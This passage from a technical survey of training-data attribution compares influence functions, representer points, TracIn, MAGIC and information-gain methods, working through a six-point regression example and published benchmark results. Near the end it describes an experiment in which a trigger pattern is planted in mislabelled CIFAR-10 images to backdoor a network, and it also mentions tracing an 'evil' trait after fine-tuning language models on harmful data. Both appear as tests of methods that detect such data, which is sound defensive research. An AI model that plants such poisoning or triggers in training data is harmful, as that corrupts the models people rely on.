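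A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, so Koh and Liang avoid computing it. They solve for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ with methods that use only products of the Hessian with vectors. Computing each training example's influence then takes one gradient and one inner product, but they must solve for a new vector for each new test example.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum and that $H$ is positive definite, which means the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The standard remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ so that it can be inverted.

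### The same six points, two different answers

We now add labels and a model to the six-point example. The points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12 have the labels 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 6, and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares, $\hat y=0.987+0.574x$. The first five labels equal their points, but the label of 12 is far too low for that pattern.

For a line fitted this way, the influence function simplifies. The rate at which the prediction at a query $q$ changes, per unit of extra weight on a training point $x_i$, is

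$$h(q,x_i)\,r_i,\qquad h(q,x_i)=\frac16+\frac{(q-14/3)(x_i-14/3)}{310/3}.$$

The residual $r_i$ is the point's label minus the line's prediction for it. The factor $h$ is the point's leverage for the query. Each point already has a weight of one unit.

| Point | Label | Residual | Leverage for query 1 | Influence at 1 | Leverage for query 11 | Influence at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.99 | 0.33 | **−0.33** | −0.12 | 0.12 |
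| 1 | 1 | −0.56 | 0.30 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.14 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.99 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 6 | −1.88 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.62 | **−1.16** |

For the query at 1, the most influential point is 0, which pulls the prediction down. For the query at 11, it is 12. The most influential point changes with the query even though the data and the line stay the same, whereas MMD-critic chooses its two prototypes (1 and 6) and criticism (12) without a query. The point at 12 lowers the prediction at 11 but raises the one at 1, because its low label pulls the right end of the line down, which tilts the left end up.

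These rates hold only for small changes in weight, and deleting one of six points is a large change. For a least-squares line, the exact effect of deletion is the estimate divided by $1-h(x_i,x_i)$, where $h(x_i,x_i)$ is the point's leverage for itself. This leverage is 0.69 for the point 12, so the effect of deleting it is about 3.2 times the estimate. The other five points lie exactly on the line $y=x$, so deleting 12 raises the prediction at 11 from 7.30 to 11. The increase is 3.70, compared with the influence-function estimate of 1.16.

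For query 1, the influence function's error changes the ranking. Deleting training example 0 raises the prediction by 0.53, but deleting example 12 lowers it by 0.56. Example 12 therefore has the largest deletion effect for both queries, although the influence function ranks it third for query 1.

In linear regression, the self-leverages add up to the number of parameters, which is 2 for this line. With 60,000 points they would average 1/30,000, and the gap between the estimated and actual effects of deleting a point would be negligible for most points. The gap could still be large for an unusual point, and we can't conclude from this that it is small for neural networks with more parameters than training examples.

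### Representer points and gradient tracing

Representer points avoid the Hessian by decomposing the scores from the network's last layer, which usually multiplies a vector of features by a matrix of weights to give each class a score. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) consider networks trained with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared size of those weights. Once the gradient has reached zero, the weights are a sum of contributions from the $n$ training examples, so the scores for a test input $t$ are exactly $\sum_i\alpha_i f_i^\top f_t$. Here $f_i$ and $f_t$ are the features of the training and test inputs, and $\alpha_i$ is $-1/(2\lambda n)$ times the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to its own scores. Each term raises or lowers a class's score, depending on its sign. When a network mistook an antelope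 for a deer, the negative terms for "antelope" led Yeh and colleagues to training images that contained antelopes but were labelled as other animals. The method treats the features as fixed, although the training examples shaped them too. A term therefore measures an example's contribution to the trained model's score, which can differ from the effect of removing the example.

Gradient tracing follows the training run. A training step on example $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which changes the loss on a test example by about $-\eta\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta)$. The best-known version, TracIn, adds up these gradient products over saved checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, class it as a "dynamic" estimator, unlike influence functions and representer points, which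 use only the final model. TracIn doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it ignores how one step alters the effect of later ones.

Leaving out the Hessian can make the scores misleading. With only the final line's gradients, the score for the six-point example becomes $(1+qx_i)r_i$. At the query 1, the top-ranked point is 12, with a score of −24.4. Even the sign is wrong, because extra weight on 12 raises the prediction at 1. Koh and Liang saw a similar problem when they left the Hessian out of the scores for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

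### How closely the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a ten-class logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misread digit, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging. The correlation for the 100 most influential images was still 0.86, but they continued training from the existing parameters after each removal instead of starting from scratch. This keeps the new model close to the old one, which favours a local estimate.

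Later tests often remove many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Each model's output on a test input is predicted by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

The most accurate current method, MAGIC, differentiates through every step of training to find how the final output responds to each training example's weight. This needs a separate pass back through training, called a replay, for every test input. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, need fewer replays because they use each one to measure a combination of test inputs and then estimate the individual scores. Of their two algorithms, MAGE is designed to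 minimise the total error over the whole table of influences, while SPELL gives each test input equal importance.

The experiments used an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, and a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from a collection of simple stories. The table shows the LDS for 500 test inputs, measured against 300 retrained models for each share of data removed.

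| Method | Replays | Images, 1% removed | Images, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

MAGIC also adds up the separate effects of training examples, so its accuracy suggests that adding them works well for small random removals, and that weaker methods fail mainly because they estimate the effects badly. But its near-perfect scores depend on repeating the same training run with every random choice held constant, so they don't measure how far the attribution would carry over to a run with another random seed. For the language model, the scores also cover only fine-tuning, not the earlier training.

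Lower total error in the influence table does not guarantee better predictions of retraining, so it can be the wrong thing to optimise. With 100 replays on the images, MAGE recovered the table with a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL. SPELL still predicted retraining better, because a few test inputs with very large influences dominate the total error.

In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) do the heavy computation before any query arrives. For each training example of interest, they slightly raise and lower its weight, take a series of gradient steps, and store how the parameters move. Computing the example's influence on a later query then takes two ordinary runs of the model, one with each altered set of parameters. This would suit a company that wants to pay a few publishers according to how much their text affects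 each answer. It is much less suited to searching millions of examples, since each one needs its own gradient steps and two runs per query.

On a handwritten-digit network with 110,000 parameters, the method had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of about 0.49, which matched or beat the other methods in the benchmark. But its correlation with the effect of removing single examples was only 0.022. Both results can hold because removing one digit from thousands has a tiny effect, which random variation in training can hide. Still, a correlation that close to zero is very little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular image caused an error.

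### Examples that the model already fits

Influence functions assign zero influence to an example that the model fits perfectly. In the six-point example, removing the point 12 leaves five points on the line $y=x$, so every residual is zero. Each point then has zero influence on every prediction, even though the five points together are the only reason the model predicts 11 at 11.

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, see this as a flaw in measuring the influence of one training example at a time. They make the model partly "unlearn" the test example, then use its new predictions as replacement labels for the training data. They then move the labels back to their original values in small steps, adding up each training example's influence along the way. The ordinary influence function is a special case with a single step, which for squared loss starts from the model's own predictions.

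On simulated linear regressions with 100 training points, Integrated Influence's improvement over influence functions depended on how noisy the labels were. With little noise in the training labels, its LDS was 0.859, against 0.856 for influence functions. With noisy training labels and clean test labels, it was 0.768 against 0.423. On 5,000 handwritten digits, Integrated Influence scored 0.164, TracIn 0.138 and influence functions 0.104, so even the best method tested predicted the results of retraining poorly.

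Zero is the correct score for the effect of removing one of the five points, because the other four still determine the line. Integrated Influence instead measures how much each point contributed compared with a chosen starting point. The scores depend on that choice, and Yang and colleagues use different starting points to find the examples that support a prediction and those that oppose it.

### Tests on language models

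The problem of well-fitted examples is worse in language models, because many documents may state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each fact from. They then measured recall, here the share of a fact's $N$ supporting documents that a method ranked in its top $N$.

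TRAK, which compresses gradients to make the calculation manageable, had a recall of about 0.9 when each fact had one document, but below 0.1 when each had 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test questions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25, an ordinary keyword-search formula, did well throughout, partly because the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

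Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual loss adds to the problem. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

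The gradient for a token shrinks towards zero when the model predicts it confidently, even if the model learned the fact from that token. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds loss instead and averaged the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

They also tested the new loss by removing the top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retraining. When they removed the most documents, factual accuracy fell by 40% with TRAK's new ranking, compared with 8% with its original ranking. For EK-FAC, using both changes increased the fall from 30% to 46%. The log-odds gradient is not the gradient of the loss that trained the model, so using it departs from the derivation above. It may work better here because people usually remove many overlapping documents together, while the derivation concerns a tiny change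 to one document.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported certain facts. For the questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct answer and on a wrong alternative. They then counted how many of the top ten contained the construction or supported the relevant fact.

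With the largest models, the best methods reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". Keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly. For facts, the best results were 35% with a general text collection and 26% with Wikipedia.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun to use. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The model may well learn partly from sentences that mention only one, so the low figures are not simply error rates. Measuring the effect of these sentences would require removing them separately and retraining the model. Sindlinger and colleagues removed them when the person,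 place or thing mentioned was rare enough in the training data, but only together with the sentences that mentioned both.

Studies that remove the top-ranked examples are still small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrains from scratch for only four test samples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) covers 270 language models of 67 million parameters, trained with different groups of sentences removed. According to the paper, even this check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect, and influence functions may miss groups of sentences that matter only together.

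In neural networks, influence functions approximate the "proximal Bregman response" rather than the result of retraining. This response is roughly how the current model would shift if an example's weight changed while penalties kept the model close to its present parameters and outputs. An influence score can therefore be accurate for this shift but wrong for a model retrained from scratch. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting a language model's training data.

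### Tracing a behaviour instead of one output

Often the thing to explain is a tendency, such as flattery or harmful advice, and any single answer is a poor stand-in for it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found that influence functions could then pick out training examples related to incidental words in the answer. They replace the test gradient with the gradient of a concept's activation. If $v$ is a direction in one layer's internal numbers that corresponds to the concept, and $a(x)$ is the layer's output for input $x$, the score of a training example $z$ is

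$$\nabla_\theta\langle v,a(x_{\text{test}})\rangle^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

They tested this on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. The harmful half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or incorrect mathematics. They ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" trait, retrained with the top-ranked ones removed or with only those kept, and had another language model rate the results from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. In the insecure-code test, training on the full mixture gave a score of about 1, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times higher.

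Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. A much simpler method, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, took 57 seconds. It measures how strongly each training example activates the concept in the model before fine-tuning.

Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples looked nothing like the behaviour, as with the mistaken mathematics. But it did best on a real collection of conversations. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" score of 0.8. Vector Filter measures similarity, without using gradients or estimating a counterfactual,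 and in this case that was enough to choose better training data.

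## Whether per-prediction scores can be turned into a dataset summary

Averaging per-prediction attribution scores over many test inputs gives each training example a single score. In practice, the highest scores mostly go to examples that the model fits badly, so those examples may not summarise the dataset well. If they did, prototypes and attribution would be the same calculation with different settings. Two results support this idea less than they appear to: a theorem that gives many attribution methods a common form, and a claim that influence functions are a special case of prototype selection.

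### A weight times a similarity

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, start from conditions that an attribution score ought to meet and work out which formulas meet them. Write $\phi(i\to t)$ for the score of training example $i$ on test input $t$. Their theorem states that, under five conditions, the score must have the form

$$\phi(i\to t)=\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x_t),$$

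where $K$ is a continuous kernel and the weight $\alpha_i$ does not depend on the test input. They call the weight "global importance" and the similarity "local importance".

Influence functions have this form because of the chain rule. The gradient of an example's loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, times the gradient of that output. The first factor is a single number for each training example, so it becomes the weight. For the least-squares line fitted to the six points, the influence of $x_i$ on the prediction at $q$ was $h(q,x_i)\,r_i$, where the residual $r_i$ is the weight and the leverage $h$ is the similarity.

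| Method | Weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Loss derivative at the end of training | Output gradients with the inverse Hessian between them |
| Representer points | Loss derivative for a refitted last layer | Last-layer features |
| TracIn | Loss derivative at each checkpoint | Output gradients at each checkpoint |

TracIn only partly fits because, with several checkpoints, its score is a sum of such products, which usually can't be rewritten as a single product. Tsai and colleagues treat TracIn as an extension with several kernels.

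The five conditions are:

- continuity: a tiny change in the test input causes only a tiny change in the scores;
- self-explanation: a training example with no effect on itself has no effect on anything else;
- symmetric zero: if $i$ has no effect on $j$, then $j$ has none on $i$, provided both affect themselves;
- symmetric cycle: multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples gives the same result in both directions;
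- irreducibility: the table of scores among any group of training examples has a determinant of at least zero.

The cycle condition does most of the work. For three examples it requires

$$\phi(1\to2)\,\phi(2\to3)\,\phi(3\to1)=\phi(1\to3)\,\phi(3\to2)\,\phi(2\to1).$$

The proof picks a reference example $r$ and gives it a weight of 1. Every other example $i$ gets the weight $\phi(i\to r)/\phi(r\to i)$. If those scores are zero, the proof goes through a chain of other examples and multiplies the ratios along the way. The cycle condition ensures that every chain gives the same weight. Dividing each score by its example's weight then leaves a number that is the same in both directions, which is the similarity. (The printed proof has the ratio upside down, but this is easy to correct.)

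On the six-point line, point 0 has a score of −0.328 on the prediction at 1, and point 1 has a score of −0.187 on the prediction at 0. The ratio of these scores is about 1.76, the same as the ratio of the two points' residuals.

The cycle condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because any weight times a symmetric function satisfies it and, apart from cases involving zeros, no other function does. Tsai and colleagues motivate the condition as a generalisation of symmetry and as a kind of conservation law, but they don't show that the real effects of removing examples and retraining satisfy it. Those effects do satisfy it for a least-squares line, because exact deletion only changes the weight from $r_i$ to $r_i/(1-h(x_i,x_i))$, apart from the sign. There is no general reason to expect this for a neural network.

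Irreducibility is meant to make the similarity positive semidefinite, as a kernel must be. Taken literally, the condition rules out influence functions because, for a single example, it requires $\phi(i\to i)$ to be at least zero. The point 0 lowers its own prediction, with a score of −0.37. The natural fix is to apply the condition to the similarities, after dividing out the weights.

### Why the weight does not measure typicality

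A dataset summary needs a number for each training example that doesn't depend on a test input. The global weight meets this requirement, but it measures how badly the model fits the example. In logistic regression the weight is $y-p$, which is close to zero for examples the model labels correctly with near certainty. A typical example usually has many similar neighbours with the same label, which makes it easy to fit and keeps its weight small.

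On the six-point line, the points ranked from largest to smallest weight are 7 (1.99), 12 (1.88), 6 (1.57), 0 (0.99), 1 (0.56) and 2 (0.14). MMD-critic's first prototype, 1, ranks fifth. With exact deletion, each point's weight is the error at that point when the line is fitted to the other five. The isolated point, 12, then has the largest weight (6.00), followed by 7 (2.55).

Tsai and colleagues also tested different ways of calculating the weight while keeping the kernel the same. For each test image, they removed up to a tenth of the training images, starting with those that most lowered the model's score for it, and retrained. On handwritten 1s and 5s, choosing the images using weights summed over the whole of training raised the score by 3.52 on average, compared with 2.41 for weights from the end of training and 1.88 for weights from a simpler model fitted to imitate the network. Tsai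 and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives carry less information once training has converged. The summed weights still don't show how typical an example is, because an example that the model is slow to fit accumulates a large weight.

The similarity half of the formula is more useful for a summary, since MMD-critic accepts any kernel. But using it as the kernel is the model-specific prototype selection that earlier methods already perform, and it leaves out the attribution weight. The result also depends on which differences between points the model captures. With the line's leverage as the kernel, all six points have the same average similarity to the data, 1/6. A line has only an intercept and a slope, so its kernel compares two sets of points only by their means and doesn't reflect whether a region is dense or sparse.

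### Are influence functions a special case of Fisher-kernel selection?

Khanna and colleagues claim a more direct link between summarising a dataset by example and tracing a prediction to its training data. Their method selects training points to represent a set of test points by maximising $z_S^\top K_S^{-1}z_S$. They state that with one test point and one selected training point, this is the same problem as finding the most influential training point.

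With a single test point $t$ and a single selected point $i$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{\kappa(i,t)^2}{\kappa(i,i)}.$$

Suppose for now that the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian. Then $\kappa(i,t)$ is the influence of $i$ on the loss at $t$, up to sign, and $\kappa(i,i)$ is the self-influence of $i$. The objective is squared influence divided by self-influence. Squaring discards the sign, and dividing by self-influence changes the ranking unless every training example has the same self-influence. On the six-point line, self-influence ranges from 0.004 at the point 2 to 2.42 at the point 12.

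The claim is also specific to the "practical" Fisher kernel, which leaves out the information matrix as a shortcut. This makes the objective less like influence functions, which use an inverse matrix between the two gradients. The table compares the scores for the prediction at 1.

| Point | Size of influence | Objective, practical kernel | Objective, full kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.33** | 1.00 | 0.293 |
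| 1 | 0.17 | **2.00** | **0.297** |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.80 | 0.290 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 1.32 | 0.077 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.013 |

The point 0 ranks first by influence, while the point 1 ranks first under both versions of the objective. The point 12 ranks third by influence but last with the full kernel.

The assumption about the two matrices requires that the loss be a negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label) and that the training labels follow the model's predicted probabilities. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, explain that the Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's predictions, while the Hessian uses the labels in the data. The two approximately agree if the model has learned the true probabilities. In logistic regression they agree exactly, because the second derivative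 of the loss doesn't involve the label. But if the Fisher matrix is estimated from gradients on the actual training labels, the agreement depends on those labels even in logistic regression.

Khanna and colleagues' proof that the matrices are equal contains an error. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the best fit, and they set the derivative of that gradient, the Hessian, to zero as well. But a function can have zero slope at a point where its second derivative is not zero. For example, the curve $x^2$ has zero slope at its lowest point, where its second derivative is 2. If the Hessian really were zero, it would have no inverse and the influence function would not exist.

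They conclude from the proof that calculating the Hessian is redundant for such losses. The proof does not justify this, but skipping the Hessian may still be a reasonable shortcut, since Barshan and colleagues found that the two matrices led to similar examples in practice.

### Influence relative to the effect on the whole model

Squared influence divided by self-influence is a sensible score in its own right. Barshan and colleagues arrived at its square root because influence functions kept returning outliers and mislabelled examples, often the same ones for very different test inputs. They looked instead for the training example that changes the test loss most for a fixed amount of change in the model.

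Write $I(i,t)$ for the influence of example $i$ on the loss at $t$. Changing the example's weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the test loss by about $\varepsilon\,|I(i,t)|$. In one version of the method, the change in the model is the typical change in its losses, which is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{I(i,i)}$. If that must stay below $\delta$, then $\varepsilon$ can be at most $\delta/\sqrt{I(i,i)}$, so the best example is the one with the largest

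$$\frac{|I(i,t)|}{\sqrt{I(i,i)}}.$$

This is "loss-relative" influence. A second version limits the change in the parameters and divides by the length of that change.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, help explain why relative influence demotes outliers. For a model with a single output, the training example's loss derivative appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its size cancels. Relative influence therefore keeps the similarity from the theorem, but only the sign of the global weight.

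Barshan and colleagues measured how often the same training images recurred across predictions. For each of 10,000 test images, they found the five training images that helped the prediction most, then counted the different images across all the lists. They also recorded the average probability the model gave to the selected images' labels, where a low probability means a high loss.

| Model | Method | Different images in the top fives | Average probability |
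|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | Influence | 4,984 | 0.27 |
| | Parameter-relative | 29,317 | 0.92 |
| | Loss-relative | 30,431 | 0.93 |
| Small neural network, CIFAR-10 photographs | Influence | 4,869 | 0.51 |
| | Parameter-relative | 26,381 | 0.91 |
| | Loss-relative | 26,550 | 0.92 |

(For relative influence on CIFAR-10, the text of their paper gives slightly different figures, 26,430 images and 0.928.)

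With ordinary influence on CIFAR-10, only 4,869 photographs filled the 50,000 places in the lists, an average of about ten places each. The scores therefore partly reduce to one global list of images that are difficult for the model. That list contains almost a tenth of the training set, so the test input still affects which images are listed.

Relative influence still finds training examples that affect the prediction. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the training image ranked most helpful by either ordinary or loss-relative influence, then retrained the logistic regression. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 with ordinary influence and 0.0086 with loss-relative influence, a difference well within the margin of error. But removing the image ranked highest by ordinary influence disturbed the training-set losses about 13 times as much.

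For example, when a network that guesses the language of a surname was given the Russian name Vasyukov, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Bakai and Jugai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other names ending in "kov". Although these names resemble Vasyukov, relative influence isn't the same as picking the closest training points. On CIFAR-10, at most 5.6% of its choices were also among the test image's nearest neighbours in pixel distance.

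Barshan and colleagues don't claim that relative influence is always better. The outliers may be useful to someone repairing a dataset but unconvincing to someone who wants a decision explained. The researchers leave a large user study to later work.

### Representer points that barely depend on the test input

Representer points can repeat across predictions much more often. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, show four test images that a network put in the same class. The representer point method returned the same three training images, in the same order, for all four.

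A representer score is $\alpha_i f_i^\top f_t$, where $f_i$ and $f_t$ are the last-layer features of training image $i$ and test image $t$. A well-trained network gives images of the same class similar features, so $f_t$ hardly changes between test images of that class. The ranking of training images then depends mainly on $\alpha_i f_i$, which is fixed for each training image. In a test with horses and cars, Sui and colleagues found that this fixed part correlated strongly with the final ranking.

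They describe the result as an explanation of the class rather than the individual prediction. But the images at the top of the list aren't chosen as prototypes of the class. Because $\alpha_i$ is a loss derivative, the ranking favours images with large errors, and the formula has no term for how closely an image resembles the rest of its class.

The rankings also changed with the strength of the penalty on the last layer's weights. If the original network had no penalty, the method has to refit the last layer with one, so the explanation may describe the modified network instead of the original. Sui and colleagues propose a weight that includes an inverse Hessian and needs no penalty. With this weight, the four images received different explanations, which stayed stable when the researchers varied the method's remaining setting. The evidence for individual explanations is mostly visual,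 but the collapse follows from the formula whenever features within a class are nearly identical.

### Adding up influence over many predictions

The simplest way to combine per-prediction scores is to add up each training example's influence across the predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd call a training example's effect on a group of test inputs "joint influence" and note that, for most methods, it is the sum of its effects on the individual inputs. Kowal and colleagues' framework also allows this, since the behaviour to explain can be the total loss over a test set.

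When a model is fitted as well as possible without a penalty, summing each training example's per-prediction scores over the training set gives exactly zero for every example, so the totals can't summarise that set. Fisher-kernel selection can't summarise it for the same reason. Totals over a separate test set are usually not zero, but they show which training examples help or harm performance on that set, not which ones are typical.

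Using the size of each influence prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. The isolated point, 12, has the largest average influence over the queries at 1 and 11, at 0.67, and prototype 1 ranks fifth of six, at 0.10. The choice of these two queries is arbitrary, so the table also shows totals over predictions at all six training points.

| Point | MMD-critic's choice | Average size, two queries | Total squared influence, six queries | Total squared relative influence, six queries |
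|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1 | prototype | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 2 | | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 6 | prototype | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 7 | | 0.39 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 12 | criticism | **0.67** | **2.42** | 1 |

The six-query totals are the self-influences. In least-squares regression, the squared leverages between a point and every training point add up to the point's leverage for itself:

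$$\sum_{t=1}^n h(x_t,x_i)^2=h(x_i,x_i).$$

So the squared influences of $x_i$ add up to $r_i^2\,h(x_i,x_i)$, which is its self-influence if the loss is half the squared residual. With exact deletion effects, the total is proportional to Cook's distance, a standard tool for finding unusual observations. The point 12 then scores about 17 times as much as the next point.

Using relative influence doesn't fix the summary, because its squares add up to 1 for every point and so all six points tie. This exact tie is a property of least-squares regression, and other models may produce a ranking. But the tie shows that removing the weight from an attribution score doesn't necessarily leave a measure of density.

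Both aggregated influence and MMD-critic single out 12, but for different reasons. If 12 were labelled 12 instead of 6, all six points would lie on the line $y=x$, and every influence would be zero. MMD-critic would still choose 12 as the criticism because it doesn't use the labels. The point 7 comes second in both influence columns, although it has a close neighbour at 6 and an ordinary position in the data.

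*Traceprop* (2026) combines scores over training examples instead of test inputs. For one test input, it takes the most influential training examples, adds up the sizes of their scores for each source of data, and corrects for how common the source is. It then multiplies the total by the size of the source's part of the test gradient. The method passed a threshold set in advance on three of four real datasets, including loan and reoffending records. It missed the threshold on the fourth, a single survey-style table that had been divided into "sources" afterwards. Source scores are easier to read than thousands of example scores, but they still explain one prediction at a time.

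### Scoring whole sets of training examples

Another drawback of ranking examples separately is that near-duplicates get nearly the same score, so the top ten could be ten copies of one photograph. Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast this with submodular selection, which picks one of several equally important points and skips the rest.

They also distinguish points that are sufficient from points that are necessary. A coreset is meant to be sufficient for training a model. Most influence methods look for necessary points, whose removal would do harm even if all the other data remained. In the earlier example of 97 nearly identical points and 3 others, none of the 97 is necessary, because removing one would leave 96 copies, but a good summary still has to include one of them.

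Tailor and colleagues therefore score whole sets. They approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses a kernel to make predictions and to estimate how uncertain they are. The kernel compares the gradients of the network's outputs. Let $k_{tt}$ be the similarity of a test input to itself, $k_S$ its similarities to the training examples in $S$, and $K_S$ the similarities among those examples. The uncertainty about the prediction after training only on $S$ is

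$$v(S)=k_{tt}-k_S^\top(K_S+\sigma^2\mathbf{1})^{-1}k_S,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed amount of noise in the labels and $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. "Information gain" is $\frac12\log(k_{tt}/v(S))$, and a greedy search adds the example that raises it most. A related score, "information loss", measures how much the uncertainty grows when $S$ is missing from the full dataset. The first asks whether a set is sufficient, and the second whether it is necessary.

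The subtracted term in $v(S)$ is Khanna and colleagues' objective for one test point, except that $\sigma^2$ is added to the diagonal and the kernel uses gradients of the output instead of the loss. The training labels therefore don't enter the uncertainty formula directly. The two families are connected because the same kind of calculation can select a diverse set for one prediction or for many.

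Whether it rewards diversity depends on the noise setting, $\sigma^2$. Suppose two identical training examples each have a similarity of 0.8 to the test input, and a third, unrelated to them, has a similarity of 0.5. Every example has a similarity of 1 to itself. Without noise, the identical pair explains $0.8^2=0.64$ of the uncertainty, no more than one of them alone. Replacing one copy with the third example raises this to $0.64+0.25=0.89$. When $\sigma^2$ is above about 1.28, the identical pair scores higher, because a second copy helps average out the noise.

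Tailor and colleagues justify using information gain in place of information loss by proving that the two agree as the noise becomes very large. But in that limit, both scores depend only on the sum of squared similarities, so they don't reward diversity. In the experiments, they chose $\sigma^2$ by testing values from a millionth to a million on separate data.

Information gain is not submodular in general, although they also state that it is and that greedy search therefore has the 63% guarantee. Suppose the prediction depends on an unknown quantity $a$, one training example measures $a+b$, and another measures only $b$. On its own, the second example gives no information about $a$, but it helps once the first is in the set, so its value increases. This is why Khanna and colleagues relied on a weaker condition for their version of the objective.

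In one experiment, Tailor and colleagues planted a small black-and-white pattern in 50 training photographs from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and changed the labels. The network learned to misclassify photographs with the pattern. For each misclassified test photograph, they checked how many of the 50 responsible training photographs each method ranked in its top 50. Information loss found all of them and information gain found 97%. Two influence estimates, EK-FAC and TRAK, found 6% and 1%, about the same as random selection. Plain similarity of the network's features found 98.5%, so the new methods' success here may come more from not using the loss than from scoring whole sets.

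Their coreset experiment tests more directly whether averaged scores can summarise a dataset. They used 500 CIFAR-10 test photographs as queries, selected a small set of training photographs, and trained a new network on that set alone. For the existing attribution methods, they averaged each training photograph's scores over the 500 queries and selected the photographs with the highest averages. For information gain, they selected the set jointly, using an approximation that ignores interactions between the queries. The table shows accuracy on other test photographs after training on 500 selected photographs, 1% of the training set.

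| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Information gain | 35.3% |
| Random | 30.8% |
| EK-FAC, averaged | 23.2% |
| TRAK, averaged | 15.7% |

Every averaged attribution method did worse than choosing photographs at random. Information loss was also much weaker than information gain, as expected of a score designed to find necessary examples.

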